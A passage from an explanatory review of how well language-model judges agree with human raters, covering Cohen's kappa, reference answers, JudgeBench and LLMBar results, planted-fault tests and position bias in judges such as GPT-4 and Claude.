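The 85 percent is also an average over easy and hard comparisons. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, leaving out ties. Agreement ranged from about 70 percent for models with similar win rates to nearly 100 percent for models with very different win rates.

A judge's average agreement with human raters depends on which systems are in the test. If a judge agrees with people on 70 percent of close comparisons and 98 percent of easy ones, its average on an equal mix is 84 percent. The 2023 set had many easy pairs, so a developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement nearer the rate for close comparisons. Two people would presumably agree less often on such pairs too, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is doing worse.

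### Cohen's kappa

Percentages also include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance two raters achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. pₑ is the sum, over all possible verdicts, of the share of comparisons in which one rater gives that verdict times the share in which the other rater does. If both raters say "A" half the time and "B" half the time, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

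The following invented example has 100 comparisons with three possible verdicts. The judge calls far fewer ties than the human.

| | Judge says A | Judge says B | Judge says tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human says A | 32 | 4 | 2 | 38 |
| Human says B | 4 | 32 | 2 | 38 |
| Human says tie | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 46 | 46 | 8 | 100 |

They agree on 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 comparisons, so pₒ = 0.68. Chance agreement is 0.38 × 0.46 + 0.38 × 0.46 + 0.24 × 0.08 = 0.37. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.49.

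Researchers often describe kappa values with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, and a kappa that is excellent for a hard task can be poor for an easy one.

### Why 85 percent became 0.48

Norman and colleagues applied both measures to their 21 judge models on MT-Bench. Raw agreement with human raters ranged from 79 to 85 percent, but kappa ranged only from 0.38 (GPT-5.4-mini) to 0.51 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers call this difference "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell answers apart.

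Their explanation is that MT-Bench has three roughly equally common labels, so that chance agreement is about one third, and that raw agreement of 80 to 85 percent then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The arithmetic doesn't work out. With agreement of 85 percent and chance agreement of one third,

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

To bring kappa down to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71 percent, which is impossible with three equally common labels. However, starting from 66 percent, GPT-4's agreement with humans in 2023 when ties count, gives

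κ = (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.49

This suggests that the two measures cover different comparisons. The paper states that raw agreement excludes comparisons that the human called a tie. It gives the standard formula for kappa without mentioning such an exclusion, and it lists the MT-Bench labels as A, B and tie. Kappa therefore probably includes ties, though the paper does not say so.

In the invented table, the judge matches the human on 64 of the 76 comparisons that the human did not call a tie, or 84 percent. Kappa over all 100 comparisons, including the 24 ties, is 0.49. Both values come from the same set of verdicts, and they are almost exactly those that Norman and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 35-point difference, about 16 points come from including the ties and the other 19 from correcting for chance.

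The paper's results for the same judges on RewardBench provide a check on this inference. Every comparison there has one preferred answer and there are no ties, so chance agreement is about 50 percent and kappa should be close to twice the raw agreement, minus one. For GPT-5.4, whose raw agreement is 94.0 percent, the formula gives a kappa of 0.88, which matches the reported value. On MT-Bench, which does have ties, the formula gives 0.67 from raw agreement of 83.6 percent, but the reported kappa is 0.46.

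*EUDAIMONIA* reports both raw agreement and kappa on the same items, using a judge that answered yes/no questions. Raw agreement between the judge and humans was 86.7 percent, hardly higher than on MT-Bench, but kappa was 0.71. Between two humans, raw agreement was 88.9 percent and kappa was 0.76.

Reporting kappa alongside raw agreement is still good advice, but a kappa of 0.48 with 85 percent raw agreement doesn't mean that most of a judge's apparent skill was luck.

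### What kappa to expect

The 21 judges have kappas from 0.38 to 0.51, which is about the level of agreement between two humans. In the 2023 study, two humans agreed on 63 percent of first-turn comparisons when ties were included. Two raters from the same group choose each verdict at the same rate on average, so with three possible verdicts their chance agreement is at least one third. Their kappa is therefore at most about 0.45. This comparison is rough because the two studies didn't use exactly the same votes, but it supports the original claim better than the low kappas alone suggest.

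Disagreement between human raters may also explain why newer models hardly improve on this test. GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.4 from 2026 have kappas of 0.451 and 0.457. If a second person often can't reproduce a vote, a better judge model can't be expected to predict it either. Norman and colleagues found much larger differences between the same judges on comparisons that have an objectively correct answer.

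People agree far more when the task is narrower. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three trained experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a correct one and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80, and 27 of 54 judge models reached the study's top tier, which required agreement at about the human level or above. One of them, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.81 there but only 0.39 on MT-Bench. The scales differ, so the exact gap means little, but a kappa measures a judge's agreement with one group of raters on one task and can't be assumed to hold for another.

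Some researchers therefore report a judge's kappa as a share of the kappa between human raters. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) does this for models judging suggested design changes. Experts reached a kappa of 0.72 with each other. GPT-5.4 reached 0.48 with the human majority, about two thirds of the experts' kappa, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, about four fifths.

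This is more informative than a fixed scale, but the paper is wrong to call the human value a ceiling, because a judge compared with the human majority can exceed it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports such a case. Three people compared 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care and reached 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judge model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 with their majority. As in the example with votes of A, A and B, this doesn't mean the judge is better than the people.

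### How good a standard human preference is

A judge can agree with people and still be wrong, because people can prefer an answer for bad reasons. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment with answers generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also influenced which errors they marked. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistencies. A judge that detects a confidently stated falsehood can therefore agree less with raters who missed it.

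*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes a similar argument from the history of machine translation, where crowd workers agreed poorly with professional raters, less well than automatic measures did. The paper also objects to asking for a single preference, because the answer doesn't show why a person preferred one text. The MT-Bench raters were more skilled than typical crowd workers, but a graduate student who judges 20 random questions will get many outside their subject.

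These studies are from 2023, but the problem remains in 2026. In July 2026, Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, introduced a leaderboard that accounts for both factual accuracy and human preference. In the same year, its team had twelve judge models evaluate 1,460 comparisons that already had a human vote. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* reports that the voter agreed with the judges only 60.6 percent of the time even when all twelve picked the same answer. With one vote per comparison, the data can't show whether the judges share a taste that voters don't have or many of the votes were careless.

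*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also found that stronger judges can agree less with voters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had kappas of 0.20 and 0.22 with Chatbot Arena votes, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.27. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this.

Zheng and colleagues tried to find out who was right when people and GPT-4 disagreed. After a rater had voted, the website showed GPT-4's explanation for the opposite verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said it was in 75 percent of cases, wanting to change their vote in 34 percent and keeping it in 41 percent. In the remaining quarter, they said GPT-4 was wrong.

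This is some evidence that many disagreements concern answers of similar quality, where either choice is defensible, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which people who saw a model's verdict tended to adopt it, even when it was clearly wrong. The MT-Bench raters had formed their own opinion first, but a fluent explanation could still have swayed them. A useful control would have been to show raters an equally fluent argument against their choice when GPT-4 had agreed with them. If they had called most of those arguments reasonable too, the 75 percent would reflect how persuasive the explanations were more than how good the verdicts were.

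### Single verdicts and rankings

Most users of a benchmark want to know which system is better, and care less about who wins a particular question. A judge can be unreliable on single questions and still get the overall order right. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60 percent of comparisons, and a judge gives the opposite verdict to theirs in a random 30 percent of cases. X's win rate according to the judge is then

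0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

X's lead shrinks, but X stays ahead, and with enough questions the judge will almost certainly rank it first. This holds only if the judge's errors don't favour either system. If the judge favours Y's style, more questions will make a wrong ranking look more certain.

A judge can also get nearly every score wrong and still rank systems correctly. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Such a judge would be useless for deciding whether an answer meets a fixed standard.

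In published results, a judge can rank systems much as humans do while agreeing poorly with them on individual verdicts. Dietz and colleagues cite work on conversational systems in which the ranking matched the human one perfectly, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tests five judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. It measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order as in the human ranking minus the share in the opposite order. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 on single verdicts but a tau of 0.89, so it ordered 34 of the 36 pairs as the voters did. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, ordered only 21 pairs as the voters did.

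The low kappas in that study are partly due to its rules. The researchers excluded human votes for a tie but still let the judges declare one, which always counted as a disagreement. Even so, the judges' rankings matched the human ranking less closely than the researchers had predicted, with a median tau of 0.67 instead of above 0.8.

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a judge's accuracy on single comparisons did not always predict how well it ranked systems, so they recommend testing rankings directly. Across a wide range of systems, the best combinations of questions, judge and scoring method produced rankings that correlated above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's. Agreement was much worse among systems with similar ratings. They had included only pairs that the human votes clearly separated, so uncertainty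 in the human ranking can't easily explain the decline.

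## Errors that judges catch and errors they miss

A judge model can rank systems much as people do and still approve answers that are plainly wrong. Average agreement hides this because the better answer in a pair is often better in several ways, so a judge can pick it without detecting any particular mistake. Researchers need answers with known faults to see which faults lower a score.

### A sum that GPT-4 could solve

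In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two answers to a school math problem. Benjamin buys five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, so he pays 100 + 90 + 90 = 280 dollars. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly, wrote that they add up to $295, and declared B correct. When given the problem without the two answers, it got $280.

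GPT-4 could do the sum itself, but a language model writes each word on the basis of all the text before it, so the confidently stated "$295" probably biased its working towards that figure. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with a logic puzzle. If oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, then bananas cost more than both. Both assistants called this conclusion false, and GPT-4 described both answers as accurate, although it solved the puzzle correctly on its own.

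Such a mistake does limited damage in a pairwise comparison of two wrong answers, whichever one wins. It matters more in single-answer grading, where the judge could give full marks to a wrong total.

Zheng and colleagues then tested two remedies on ten math questions that LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B had answered. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. A judgment counted as a failure if it called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the standard prompt, 6 times when instructed to solve the problem before grading, and 3 times when the prompt included its own earlier solution as a reference.

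The reference answer gave GPT-4, the judge, no new knowledge, but GPT-4 had written it before seeing the answers it would grade, so mistakes in those answers could not influence the reference. A judge that solves the problem during grading can still copy an error, as GPT-4 did on a question about how many whole numbers satisfy |x + 5| < 10 (there are 19). The fall from 14 failures to 3 is hard to explain by chance, but with only ten questions, the difference between 6 and 3 is weak evidence of a real improvement.

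### References that help and references that harm

A judge's own reference answer can help only if the judge gets the problem right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when it doesn't. They used the 40 math and reasoning questions in MT-Bench (20 conversations with two turns each) and 160 new questions on business and finance. Six models answered all 200. Analysts with finance degrees marked each answer correct or incorrect, and any error made an answer incorrect.

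Five of the models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's verdicts and the analysts' labels, separately for questions GPT-4o had itself answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

| Reference in the prompt | All questions | Questions GPT-4o got right | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
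| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own solution | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Solution written by a person | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

On questions that GPT-4o could answer, giving it its own solution raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.78. This fits the bookshop example, in which the judge could solve the problem but the answers misled it. On questions it had got wrong, its own solution didn't help and may even have lowered kappa, although the sample is too small to be sure. With a correct reference, GPT-4o judged answers to these questions almost as well as answers to the others.

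A judge that solves most of a benchmark will look reliable on average but give poor verdicts on the hardest questions. Those questions are often the ones that distinguish strong systems from one another, so the average can be misleading.

A correct reference makes the task easier because the judge can compare two texts instead of solving the problem. That comparison still takes some understanding. When Krumdick and colleagues picked the answer that shared the most wording with the reference, as measured by ROUGE, kappa was 0.26, and the best method based on similarity of meaning reached 0.38. With the same references, the weakest judge model reached 0.50 and the strongest 0.87.

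Krumdick and colleagues also concluded that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge that writes its own, but their results support this only for single-answer grading, not for pairwise comparison. In single-answer grading, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Qwen 0.56.

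The study also found that 15 of MT-Bench's 40 math and reasoning reference answers were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign when it wrote the reference and got 0. It then wrongly claimed that the three points lie on a line. A judge that relies on this reference will mark down every system that answers 3.

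To measure the harm, the researchers altered correct references so that they led to a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could solve, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the altered ones. A reference copied from an unrelated question did no harm (kappa was 0.50), presumably because a judge can detect that it doesn't apply. A nearly correct solution does more harm because it looks relevant.

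Wrong references mostly made judges reject correct answers. They had less effect on incorrect answers, which usually differed from the wrong reference too. Faulty references therefore lower the best systems' scores most. If a system answers all 15 affected MT-Bench questions correctly and the judge takes five points off each answer, its overall score drops by 75/160, or about 0.47 points, while a system that gets the same questions wrong loses almost nothing. The real effect is probably smaller, since some references were only inconsistent and judges sometimes detected that a reference was wrong and overruled it. Even so, anyone who compares strong systems on MT-Bench should use the corrected references that Krumdick and colleagues published.

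Good references needn't take much expert time, as long as someone has made sure they are correct. The finance questions took experts about an hour each to create, but the study also tested solutions that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. These gave a kappa of 0.61, not significantly different from the 0.69 for human references.

### Reasoning errors and the JudgeBench results

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that a model that struggles to solve a problem will also struggle to recognize a correct solution. They took hard questions whose answers a program can check and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When some attempts were right and others wrong, they paired a right one with a wrong one. Both answers in a pair therefore come from the same model and have a similar style, so the judge has few clues apart from the error itself.

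Of the resulting 350 pairs, 154 test college-level knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 math and 42 programming. The researchers also removed answers that a program had marked wrong only because of their format, since a judge could have identified them by their odd format alone.

Each judge was given every pair in both orders. It got credit for choosing the correct answer twice, or for choosing it once and calling a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 56.6 percent with the Arena-Hard prompt, in which the judge first writes its own answer, and 50.9 percent with a prompt for a verdict alone. A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the correct answer in both orders only 25 percent of the time, so Tan and colleagues were too harsh in describing such results as little or no better than random guessing, although GPT-4o did fail on more than four pairs in ten.

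The models were about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the original problems. GPT-4o got 54.6 percent right as a solver and 56.6 percent as a judge, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6 and 64.3 percent. The chance of guessing correctly differs between the two tasks, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but the differences between subjects are informative. GPT-4o did better as a judge than as a solver in math (75.0 percent against 58.9) but worse in programming (59.5 against 73.8), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse as a judge (64.3 against 88.1).

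This is likely because a careful reader can see a wrong step in a math solution, while a bug may appear only when the program runs on an unusual input. Running the program is safer than asking a judge whether it works.

Models also had particular trouble judging their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 percent as a judge on pairs of GPT-4o's answers, but only 44.8 percent on a second set made from its own answers. Some of that drop came from the second set being harder, since GPT-4o's score also fell, though only from 56.6 to 53.9 percent.

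Judges have become much better at this test. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 80.9 percent under the same strict rule. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct labels 95.6 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4 percent.

The 2026 figures come from one judgment per pair and exclude ties, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 56.6 percent. Under these easier rules GPT-4o scored 66.7 percent, which can fairly be compared with the 96 percent from 2026.

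The 96 percent agreement may slightly overstate how often the two judges were right. If only two verdicts were possible, it would correspond to a kappa of 0.91 for Opus and 0.93 for Gemini, but the study reports 0.88 and 0.84. Ties probably count towards kappa but not towards agreement, as on MT-Bench. If so, Opus chose the correct answer in about 94 percent of all pairs and Gemini in about 92 percent. Both would still miss only a small share of errors that GPT-4o often overlooked.

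Some recent judges did worse. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on 81.2 percent of pairs and DeepSeek V3.2 on 79.1 percent. Norman and colleagues had switched off reasoning for both models, as they had for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the scores might be higher with it on.

A judge's agreement with MT-Bench's human votes is a poor guide to whether it can find errors. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench GPT-4o's was 0.31 and GPT-5.4's was 0.61. Agreement with human preference should not be the only reason to choose a judge if correct answers matter.

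### False facts and invented details

A judge can find a reasoning error by rechecking the steps, but it can't find a false fact this way if it doesn't know the truth. Tan and colleagues found that letting o3-mini reason for longer raised its score from 69 to 90 percent on reasoning puzzles and from 83 to 100 percent on programming, but only from 63 to 68 percent on knowledge questions. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also scored higher on programming (93 percent) than on knowledge (59 percent).

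Newer judges must have improved on knowledge questions too. If Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 6 percent of the 350 pairs, or about 22, it was right on at least about 85 percent of the 154 knowledge pairs, even if every miss was among them. But these are exam questions with settled answers, and a judge may be much less accurate on questions about a recent event or a small company.

False statements can also escape notice because the rest of the answer is good. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, the user asked for three examples of how bond purchases by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, affect daily life. LLaMA-13B produced a list that kept repeating "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B wrote clear paragraphs about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer and correctly criticized LLaMA's for its repetition and lack of examples.

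GPT-4 also called Vicuna's answer accurate, although it included the claim that bond purchases may raise interest rates, when they normally lower them. The verdict was right because Vicuna's answer was far more useful, but GPT-4 did not penalize the false claim. In single-answer grading, the same oversight could have led to too high a score.

Invented details are even harder for a judge to catch. If a travel post about Hawaii describes a dinner at a restaurant that doesn't exist, the judge would have to know every restaurant on the islands to be sure. A reference post about other restaurants wouldn't help, and MT-Bench has no references for such questions anyway. For a summary or a report, the judge can compare the text with its source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that the judge found many more errors when it could do this. Without a source or a search tool, a high score for a factual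 text shows mainly that the judge found it plausible.

### Broken instructions and missing content

A judge can detect some faults from the prompt and answer alone, such as four examples when the user asked for exactly three. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the fault when the answer is otherwise attractive.

Tan and colleagues proposed that a judge should first check whether an answer does what the user asked, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Spain. "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2" because it attempts the question, even though it is wrong and "1+1=2" is true. MT-Bench's prompts set no such order, so a lively style may offset a failure to follow instructions.

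LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether a judge can pick the one answer in a pair that follows the instruction. Many of the pairs are adversarial, meaning the faulty answer has qualities that could mislead a judge. When Tan and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on the adversarial pairs, the best and worst scores were 33 percentage points apart.

The gap between strong and weak judges remains large. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested current models on all 419 LLMBar pairs. The best judge, GLM-5.1, chose the right answer in 90.0 percent of them. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 46.3 percent for the smallest (1.7 billion parameters), which is no better than guessing, to 67.8 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version.

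On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons with human labels, the same two Qwen3 models scored 77.9 and 76.9 percent. The larger model had no advantage, although it was much better at noticing when an answer broke instructions. This resembles the contrast between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, perhaps for the same reason. In ordinary pairs, a judge can often pick the better answer from general signs of quality. These signs fail when the pairs were chosen to make them misleading, or when two strong systems both write well.

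A program can check whether an answer follows many kinds of instructions more reliably than a judge can. For example, it can count the examples in a list or test whether every sentence in the rewritten Hawaii post starts with the letter A. The judge then only needs to assess the qualities that the program can't check.

Missing content is harder to detect, because every sentence in an incomplete answer may be correct. GPT-4 detected that LLaMA-13B's answer about the Federal Reserve lacked proper examples, but that answer was almost empty. A single missing warning in a long, fluent answer is much easier to overlook. Unless the prompt mentions the warning, the judge has to identify the need for it unaided.

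This is why specific criteria, such as the question about nuts in the dessert recipes, help so much. A reference answer can help in the same way if the judge checks the answer against it point by point, but it may include points that a good answer could leave out. A list of required points makes it clearer what should lower the score.

### Tests with planted faults

JudgeBench and LLMBar present the judge with two answers, which hints that one of them is probably worse. Single-answer grading provides no such hint. Researchers can test how well a judge detects errors in single-answer grading by taking an acceptable answer, damaging it in one way and checking whether the verdict changes.

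In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2024) damaged the facts, reasoning, coherence or instruction-following of answers and had judge models evaluate them. The judges often failed to detect the drop in quality, according to a summary in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026).

Dev and colleagues developed software that creates such tests automatically. In one test, a language model rewrites an answer so that it keeps its topic and structure but should get the opposite verdict. They ran this test on two safety benchmarks with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On HarmBench, which covers harmful content, the judges gave the new correct verdict in 63 percent of cases on average. On FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety, they averaged 50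 percent, with individual judges ranging from 30 to 70 percent.

These results are alarming for a yes/no decision, but they come from only about ten answers per benchmark, so one answer can move a judge's result by up to 10 points. The quality of the rewrites is also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, another model checked them, and human reviewers then accepted them without changes. If a rewrite did not reverse the correct verdict, the test would count a judge that was right as wrong.

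In the same study, researchers planted violations in 16 records of AI agents doing multi-step tasks. People reviewed these more thoroughly and corrected 14 of the 16. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The researchers also edited records so that they met the requirements. Opus judged 15 of 16 of these correctly, and Gemini only 12.

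Opus was therefore more likely to miss a violation, while Gemini was more likely to object to acceptable answers. With 16 records, the exact differences mean little. They do show why a test of judges needs good answers as well as damaged ones, since a judge that rejected everything would catch every planted fault.

### Differences with no answer key

The progress on JudgeBench concerns questions with a correct answer. Fifty of MT-Bench's 80 questions have no reference answer, and many of them couldn't have a definitive one. When two competent answers differ in depth, originality or judgment, the only standard is what knowledgeable people think of them.

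In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions about open problems, and ten researchers in the field rated them from 1 to 5. The judge model sees two proposals and has to predict which one a researcher preferred.

The researchers' first ratings were nearly useless as a standard, because two people who had rated the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues then had the raters discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a method would work, but others arose because someone had misread the text. Among revised ratings that a researcher was strongly confident in, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68 percent.

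The final benchmark also requires the proposals to differ by at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77 percent.

Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 study, matched the preferred choice in 60 percent of pairs. The other models scored so close to 50 percent that chance could explain their results, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at other tasks. Each result is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the order of the models is unreliable, but the gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is probably real.

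Fable 5 did benefit from more reasoning, according to Baig and colleagues. Its score rose from 48 percent at the lowest effort setting to 60 percent at the highest. It did about as well, at 58 percent, when it scored each proposal separately. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. In their explanations, models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is weak evidence of whether a new proposal is good.

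The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, a problem directly relevant to chat evaluation. Their instructions, like those for the human raters, told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall result of 60 percent implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs.

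Eighteen pairs are very few, but the pattern makes sense. It is easier to check whether a text answers a question than whether its central idea is worth pursuing, so a judge that can't assess the idea may score the text on whether it answers the question. This habit would often go unnoticed in MT-Bench, where answering the question is part of the task.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found a similar problem in management research. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, they asked eleven frontier models to sort short research pitches into four levels of quality. On average, the models barely beat chance. Models they trained further on journals' publication decisions did better, so the pitches contained signs of quality that the general-purpose models had failed to use. Journals make mistakes too, but their decisions gave the models a consistent standard to learn.

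Grading legal work at an expert level also remains difficult for judge models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment with the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. When one language model graded the exam answers of others, its grades differed substantially from the examining committee's.

These tasks are much harder than choosing the better of two travel posts, so the results don't mean that MT-Bench judges are guessing. Most pairs from 2023 differed in obvious ways. But two leading systems in 2026 will usually both write a fluent and relevant post, and the remaining differences may be the kind that judges handle worst. People may not agree on such differences either, given the 53 percent agreement among researchers.

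### Fault types and how often judges notice them

| Fault | How judges do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty or repetitive answer next to a full one | Usually caught | GPT-4 criticized such an answer for its repetition and lack of examples (Zheng and colleagues, 2023; a single example) |
| Reasoning, math or programming error in one of two similar answers | Usually caught by the best current judges | 96% agreement without ties for Claude Opus 4.6, 67% for GPT-4o (Norman and colleagues, 2026) |
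| Broken instruction in an otherwise attractive answer | Usually caught by strong judges, often missed by small ones | 90% for GLM-5.1, 46% for the smallest Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues, 2026) |
| Wrong answer to a question the judge can't solve | Caught only with a correct reference | Kappa of 0.80 with a human reference, 0.28 with none (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) |
| Missed requirement from earlier in a conversation | Caught only with specific criteria | 94% agreement with a specific question, 37% with general criteria (Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) |
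| Error in a text based on a source | Caught much more often with the source | Share of errors found rose by 32 points (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, 2026) |
| Reversed content in an answer that keeps its topic and structure | Often missed | 50% and 63% correct verdicts on two safety benchmarks (Dev and colleagues, 2026; very small samples) |
| Less promising idea in a competent research proposal | Often missed | 60% for the best model, about 77% for researchers (Baig and colleagues, 2026) |

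## Answer order, length and formatting

Errors like those in the table above should lower an answer's score. An answer's position in the prompt should have no effect, and its length and formatting should count only if they make it more useful. Researchers test how each of these features affects scores by changing only that feature and keeping the answer's content the same, or nearly the same.

### The same answers in both orders

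In 2023, GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna-13B, and preferred whichever came first. When GPT-3.5's list came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and broader because it covered dress code and language. When Vicuna's list came first, GPT-4 said the same of it because it mentioned forms of address and eye contact. GPT-4 cited real features of the list each time, so someone who read only one explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

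To measure how often this happens, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65 percent of the pairs, favoured the first answer in 30 percent and favoured the second in 5 percent. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46 percent of pairs. Claude-v1, which strongly preferred the first answer, was consistent in only 24 percent. Part of its preference was for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56 percent, and it then favoured the second answer more often than the first.

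The prompt told the judges to ignore the order of the answers. A shorter prompt, without that instruction or the request for an explanation, gave GPT-4 a consistency of 62.5 percent. The two results differ by two pairs out of 80, so the instruction seems to have had very little effect.

Consistency varied widely by subject, from 36 percent for humanities questions, 42 percent for writing and 44 percent for science knowledge to 86 percent for both math and coding. A math answer usually ends in a result that is right or wrong, which gives a judge a much clearer basis for choosing than it has with two decent essays. But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong, if it picks the same incorrect solution twice.

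The effect of answer order also nearly disappeared when one system was much better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 67.5 percent of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and in 98.8 percent of those between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5 percent, but made each call four times as expensive and did not noticeably improve agreement with human raters. For GPT-3.5, the examples mostly moved the preference from the first answer to the second.

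### Order effects in newer judges

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between the share of wins for the first position and one half:

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Bias across the 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, even though it is in the same family as the least biased judge.

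Reversals in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but its verdict changed with the order in 18.1 percent of comparisons, sometimes favoring the answer shown first and sometimes the one shown second. Some of these changes are random, since judges sometimes change their verdict even when the order stays the same.

The largest published values also look too high for the formula. If the same answer wins in both orders, each position gets one win, so only reversed pairs can move a position's share of wins away from one half. If the judge declares few ties, the bias can be at most half the share of reversed pairs. Qwen 3 8B reversed 18.9 percent of its verdicts, so its bias should be at most about 0.095, half the reported value. The numbers for Gemini 2.5 Flash are off by the same factor. The published values may be twice what the formula gives,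 in which case the ranking of the judges is still correct.

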